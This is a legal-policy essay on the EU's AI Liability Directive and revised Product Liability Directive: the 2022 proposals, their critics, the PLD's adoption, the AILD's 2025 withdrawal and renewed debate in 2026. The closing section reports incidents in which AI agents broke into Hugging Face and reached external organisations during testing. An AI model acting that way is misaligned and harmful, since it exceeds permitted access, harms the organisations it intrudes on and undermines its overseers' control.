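Seven weeks after the Commission published the proposals, Staudenmayer presented them at *Liability for AI*, a colloquium held in Münster on 17 and 18 November 2022. The programme lists his opening talk as "Commission initiatives dealing with AI liability". The organisers described the colloquium as the first expert event on the subject. His audience included several of the proposals' critics.

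He also co-wrote the introduction to the resulting book, *Liability for AI*, with Lohsse and Schulze. The introduction's headings refer to a holistic, a targeted and a coherent approach. The Commission's memorandum also uses the first two terms, "holistic" for proposing the AILD and the revised PLD together and "targeted" for harmonising only a few rules of proof. The shared terms suggest that the editors were explaining the Commission's design, but the headings alone cannot show whether they also criticised it.

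The AILD fits, in one respect, the "careful readjustment" that the three editors recommended in 2019, since it adjusted fault-based liability without changing its foundations.

The difference is large for operators, though. If the supermarket followed all the instructions and the robot still broke the pedestrian's wrist, the strict operator liability that the editors favoured in 2019 would entitle her to compensation. Under the AILD she would get nothing from the supermarket, because it was not at fault and so no presumption could apply. She could only hope for a claim against the manufacturer or a strict liability rule in national law.

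The Commission's argument about timing is a partial answer. After some years of use, legislators would know more about which robots were dangerous, and insurers would know more about what to charge. But people harmed during those years would bear part of the losses. The impact assessment itself lists certain mobile robots among the products companies were already starting to deploy.

### The critics

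Wagner doubted that the EU needed a second directive at that stage of technological development, and he subtitled a 2023 article on the AILD "Viel Rauch, wenig Feuer" (much smoke, little fire). The revised PLD would already make software producers liable without fault, and a victim who can choose will usually prefer that claim. However, product liability does not cover a supermarket that misuses a robot with no defect, and it does not compensate companies or cover every kind of loss. The AILD was meant for these cases. How much it would have added depends on how often they occur, which nobody could measure in 2022.

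Hacker also criticises this division, but he wants more EU law. He calls the contrast between a fault-based AILD and a strict PLD "fictional" and wants one fully harmonising regulation in place of two poorly coordinated directives. A single law would be simpler for companies and victims. But Wagner's objection to the Parliament's 2020 plan, that some countries would have to withdraw more generous rules, would also apply to full harmonisation.

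Hacker also objects to using the AI Act's list of high-risk systems for liability, because a risk to society is different from a risk to an individual. The Commission limited disclosure to these systems because the AI Act requires detailed records only for them, and it did not want to impose the same paperwork on everyone else. Kullas and Harta reply that victims of other AI systems have just as much trouble obtaining evidence, and suggest extending Article 3 to all AI systems. Their suggestion seems workable, since a court can only order a company to disclose evidence that it already has. Kullas and Harta also find the phrase "excessively difficult" in Article 4 too vague.

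Frederico Oliveira da Silva of the consumer organisation BEUC, who sat on the colloquium's closing panel, called the proposal "an obstacle course for consumers". The delivery robot case supports that description. To claim for a broken wrist, the pedestrian must request the records, persuade a judge that her claim is plausible, prove a breach of the right sort of duty and perhaps argue about what evidence is reasonably accessible. The Commission could answer that she would face more obstacles without the AILD, and that group actions would let victims share the cost. But group actions work best when one system harms many people in the same way, which a single collision on a pavement rarely does.

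Karl Ortmann of the German Insurance Association represented insurers on the panel, and his comments in *Liability for AI* deal mostly with the revised PLD. Helmut Heiss of the University of Zurich examined compulsory insurance more closely in the same book. He wrote in a heading that the need for EU insurance obligations "is not directly related" to harmonising liability law. Legislators could, for instance, require the supermarket to insure its robots while keeping liability dependent on fault, as many countries do for doctors. The Commission had combined strict liability and compulsory insurance in its more ambitious option and postponed both. In the Commission's defence, the incident data from the monitoring programme would have helped insurers price a risk they had little experience with.

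A chapter by Christiane Wendehorst, of the University of Vienna, has sections on "the real 'accountability gap'", vicarious operator liability and operator liability for non-compliance. Vicarious liability means answering for someone else's conduct, and the Commission's expert group had wanted to extend it to machines that replace human helpers. Without such a rule, a supermarket that would have to compensate a pedestrian injured by a careless courier may owe nothing if its robot causes the injury, unless the supermarket itself was at fault. That falls short of the Commission's aim of equal protection, and making fault easier to prove does not help when the supermarket was not at fault. Member states could have closed the gap by treating the robot like an employee, but the pedestrian's protection would then have varied from country to country, which the Commission had wanted to prevent.

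## Why did one proposal become law and the other fail?

The Parliament and the Council signed the revised PLD on 23 October 2024, about two years after the Commission proposed it. The negotiations were largely free of conflict, according to Clemens Danda's opening chapter in Ebers, Gsell and colleagues' *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (2025), a German volume on the reform. One likely reason is that the two institutions were updating a law that national courts and insurers had worked with for decades. The AILD had no such predecessor and would have brought EU rules into fault-based liability, which member states had mostly governed themselves.

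### What the revised PLD covers

In 2019, Staudenmayer and his co-editors left open whether a programmer could be liable as a producer. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settled this question. Software is a product whether it is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as a subscription service, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Mere information is not a product, so a wrong dosage in an e-book falls outside the directive. Courts may find it harder to classify a wrong dosage from a medical chatbot, because the chatbot is an AI system that produces information.

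Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. They lose the exemption if they charge for it, or if they ask for personal data and use it for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that builds free software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

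The directive also limits the manufacturer's defence that a defect arose only after the sale. That defence no longer works if the defect comes from software, an update or a machine-learning algorithm within the manufacturer's control, or if the manufacturer failed to supply a security update that the product needed to stay safe. It may still work if the owner did not install an update that the manufacturer supplied. In *Smart Products*, Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer asked whether a consumer should have a direct claim against the manufacturer over a missing update. The directive gives her a claim for the resulting injury or damage, but it does not oblige anyone to provide the update.

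Courts must consider how an AI product's ability to keep learning after it is sold affects its safety. The recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. However, the European Parliament and Council kept the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, which the Commission's expert group had wanted to abolish for such products. The manufacturer must now show that the defect was undiscoverable the whole time it controlled the product, and member states may exclude the defence for particular types of product. It is unclear how the defence fits with the recital on unexpected behaviour, because the manufacturer of a robot that learned to cut corners could argue that no test available at the time would have revealed this behaviour.

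Compensation now covers medically recognised psychological harm and the destruction or corruption of data, such as family photographs deleted by a faulty app. There is usually no loss to compensate if the owner has a free backup. Danda points out that the directive does not limit data claims to particular kinds of data. He thinks it may cover digital assets that a software fault destroys or makes inaccessible, which would considerably extend product liability.

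### Proof under the revised PLD

The claimant must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the directive helps her much as the AILD would have. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, including documents it must compile for the purpose, and can require the evidence to be presented in a form that is easy to understand. That should make it less useful for a company to overwhelm a claimant with raw data. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer disobeys the order, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule, such as a legal duty to log its own operation, or if it obviously malfunctioned.

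Another rule lets claimants in technically complex cases show only that the defect or the causal link is likely, if proving it would be excessively difficult even after disclosure. Kullas and Harta found the phrase "excessively difficult" too vague in the AILD, but here the recitals explain it at some length. Courts should consider, for example, whether the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant need not prove that the difficulty exists, but the manufacturer can contest all of these points.

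The AILD would have regulated disclosure before a lawsuit and disclosure by people who are not parties to it. The European Parliament and Council left both to national law, so a victim who does not yet know whom to sue gets less help from the revised PLD.

If the pedestrian injured by the delivery robot sued its manufacturer, and the software was too complex to analyse, she would have to show only that the robot was probably defective. The manufacturer would reply that the supermarket had sent the robot down a lane that the instructions ruled out. That defence might fail, because a product must also be safe in reasonably foreseeable use, including some kinds of misuse, and it is foreseeable that a supermarket would take a short cut. But if the robot was as safe as the public could expect, the claim against the manufacturer would fail. The supermarket is not liable under the directive for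 misusing a robot that is not defective, so she would have to prove its fault under national law, without the AILD's presumption.

Other victims cannot claim under the directive. Companies cannot claim for their own losses, and individuals cannot claim for property used only for work. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. An applicant rejected in a biased recruitment process must therefore rely on other laws, though the AILD would have helped them prove their claim. Since the revised PLD is a full harmonisation measure, member states may not add stricter product liability rules unless the directive allows it. They can still make operators strictly liable, because that is a different kind of claim.

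The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to carry the directive into national law. The 1985 directive continues to apply to older products, so for some years two pedestrians hit by similar robots could have different rights. An older robot that changes substantially through an update or its own learning may be an exception, because the recitals treat it as a new product from that moment.

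### How the AILD fell behind

The Parliament and the Council suspended work on the AILD until they had adopted the AI Act. This order made sense because the AILD relied on the Act's definitions and duties. But it delayed the European Commission's updated version of the AILD until July 2024, four months after the Parliament had approved the revised PLD. By then the AILD's supporters had to explain what it would add to a product liability law that already covered software.

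Many governments had never been keen on the AI Liability Directive. Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that diplomats were indifferent from the beginning. Nearly two years after the proposal, Linklaters' *EU AI Liability Directive on hold* described both the Parliament and the Council as sceptical. The Council had held only preliminary discussions. Agence Europe's *Timetable for AI liability directive coming into focus* reported that Hungary, which chaired the Council's meetings in the second half of 2024, had paused work on the proposal for a time, and that Poland planned to resume it in 2025.

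The Parliament's legal affairs committee was in charge of the proposal, and Axel Voss, a German conservative, was its rapporteur, the member who steers a proposal through. The committee asked for a further impact assessment, which Hacker wrote and the Parliament published in September 2024. Hacker recommended covering general-purpose AI and other software, and replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability. These changes would have answered several of his earlier criticisms, but governments that had shown little interest in a modest law would have had to agree to a much larger one.

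The internal market committee, which had to give an opinion, was more hostile. Its rapporteur, the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski, said on 28 January 2025 that he rejected the text. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports his argument that legislators should first see the full effect of the revised PLD. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said that stakeholders knew of no case that existing law did not cover. Social Democrats and the radical left supported the proposal. Voss replied that the directive could bring together 27 national liability laws, but he was ready to consider dropping it if it added no value.

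Hahn's point described the case law well, and the Commission itself had found no court cases when it proposed the AILD. But it is weaker as an argument that no gap exists, because a claim "covered" by national law can still fail if the victim cannot prove it, and people who expect to fail seldom sue. Złotowski's advice to wait was more persuasive, though its drawback was a long delay, since the revised PLD would not apply until the end of 2026 and its effects would take years to appear in judgments.

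### The withdrawal

Two weeks after that debate, on 11 February 2025, the Commission adopted its work programme for the year and listed the AILD among the proposals it intended to withdraw. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission's reason was "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission said it would consider whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.

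On 18 February, Ioana Mazilescu explained the decision to withdraw the AILD to the internal market committee. She was deputy head of DG JUST's digital transition unit, which Staudenmayer headed, and this suggests that the AILD had moved there from the contract law unit. According to Sasdelli, she attributed the withdrawal mainly to difficulties with the file. She was speaking for the Commission, so her explanation is not evidence of what Staudenmayer thought.

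Voss did not believe the official reason. He told the IAPP that the Commission had given in to technology companies that were "terrified" of being held accountable. The industry wanted the AILD gone, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association Europe welcomed the decision. The timing also suggests that the Commission's priorities had changed. Seven months earlier it was still updating the proposal, but in February its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised at an AI summit in Paris to cut red tape.

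But the resistance in the Council was real and older than the simplification campaign, so both could have contributed to the withdrawal. A proposal that few governments wanted was easy to give up. The Commission can be criticised for saying that no agreement was "foreseeable". The Polish presidency was willing to continue, and Voss planned to present his draft in June, with votes in early 2026. The Commission ended the negotiation before either Parliament or the Council had taken a position.

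Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave a different defence to the legal affairs committee in April. She argued that the AILD would not have created uniform rules because member states implement directives differently. Kroet's *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules* quotes her as favouring regulations. She also argued that the EU should fully apply the AI Act before proposing more rules.

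Virkkunen's first argument has some force, because the Commission had designed the AILD as a minimum standard. But it is an argument for replacing the directive with a regulation, much as Hacker had recommended. The second argument confuses prevention with compensation. The AI Act sets rules for how companies must prevent harm and lets authorities fine them, but it does not compensate the people harmed. Voss said that liability rules were needed "to create a true digital single market", while Hahn considered product liability and national tort law sufficient.

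In *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (2025), Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green on the legal affairs committee, lists harms that he says the revised PLD misses. Damage to professional tools and accidents caused by badly managed deployment are good examples. A manufacturer's failure to instruct users properly is a poor example, because the revised PLD expressly makes instructions part of the test for a defect. He also argues that uncertainty about 27 legal systems will discourage investment. Staudenmayer and his co-editors made the same economic argument in 2019, also with little direct evidence.

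Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had helped negotiate the AI Act, wrote to von der Leyen, Virkkunen and the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath. They asked the Commission to include an updated AILD in its next digital simplification package, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. But in May the internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and urged the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it.

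The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee then considered challenging the withdrawal at the EU's Court of Justice, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU parliamentary committee to vote on AI liability withdrawal challenge next week*. A similar legal action over a withdrawn bill on patents offered a model. The committee voted against a lawsuit on 3 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

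### A study that agreed with neither side

While the withdrawal was pending, the legal affairs committee received a study it had requested from Andrea Bertolini, a private law professor. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025) recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. The Parliament published the study in July, but the opinions are Bertolini's own.

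Bertolini opposed a plain withdrawal because member states would then pass different national laws. Germany already had a law on automated driving, and Italy was considering a bill on AI. But he thought adopting the AILD unchanged would be even worse. In his view, the presumption covered too small a part of the causal chain to justify what a claimant had to prove first. It also left so much to judges that results would vary between countries anyway. He expected that courts would soon go back to familiar national rules, and the EU would have lost its chance to pass something better.

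Bertolini is about as critical of the revised PLD, which still makes liability depend on a lack of safety. A well-designed system can cause harm without being defective, and he sees no rule in the directive that would make those who profit from the system pay for that harm. He cites the few cases victims have brought under the 1985 directive, and the even fewer they have won, as evidence that product liability works poorly. That evidence is ambiguous, since insurers may settle many good claims before they reach court.

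Bertolini's preferred rule would make the person who controls the system and profits from it liable without fault. That operator could insure the risk, include the cost in its prices and recover money from others in the supply chain. The injured pedestrian would have a single defendant and would not need disclosure or presumptions about fault. This rule is much closer to what Staudenmayer and his co-editors favoured in 2019 than to what the Commission proposed in 2022. Bertolini would accept a clearly defined fault rule for high-risk systems as a second-best option.

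The study makes a good case that a strict rule would be simpler to apply than the AILD, but its argument is politically weak. The Council's reluctance stopped the AILD, and strict liability would interfere more with national law. A simpler rule might still have attracted governments that saw no point in a complicated one. Nobody tested this, because the Commission never proposed strict liability for operators to them.

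### Renewed calls in autumn 2026

The subject returned after accidents of a kind that had hardly come up in the 2022 debate. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Commission began looking into incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached external organisations during testing. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, says that Benifei, Voss and other members of the Parliament saw these incidents as signs of gaps in the law.

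On 22 October 2026 the Parliament debated global AI governance and spent much of the debate on the withdrawn directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers AI testing and development. She said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and its manufacturer has to pay for the damage.

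Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who had co-led the Parliament's work on loosening the AI Act, replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on another planet. She said the EU already had a full rulebook and needed to lead in developing AI if it wanted to shape global rules. Voss, from the same political group, instead proposed an international inspection regime with mandatory testing and liability requirements. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the AILD but had met "a big reluctance by the Council", according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). He added that the AI Act and the revised PLD already covered some aspects of liability.

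The phone charger example supports the revised PLD more than it supports a new law, since that directive treats the maker of defective AI software much like the maker of a defective charger. The break-in at Hugging Face is a stronger argument for a new law. Hugging Face is a company, so it cannot claim under the revised PLD, and an agent still in testing may not count as a product on the market. The AILD would have covered companies, but its disclosure rules applied only to high-risk systems, and Hugging Face would still have had to prove that OpenAI was at fault. Van Sparrentak's proposal to cover testing and development would therefore require rules beyond those in the text the Commission withdrew.
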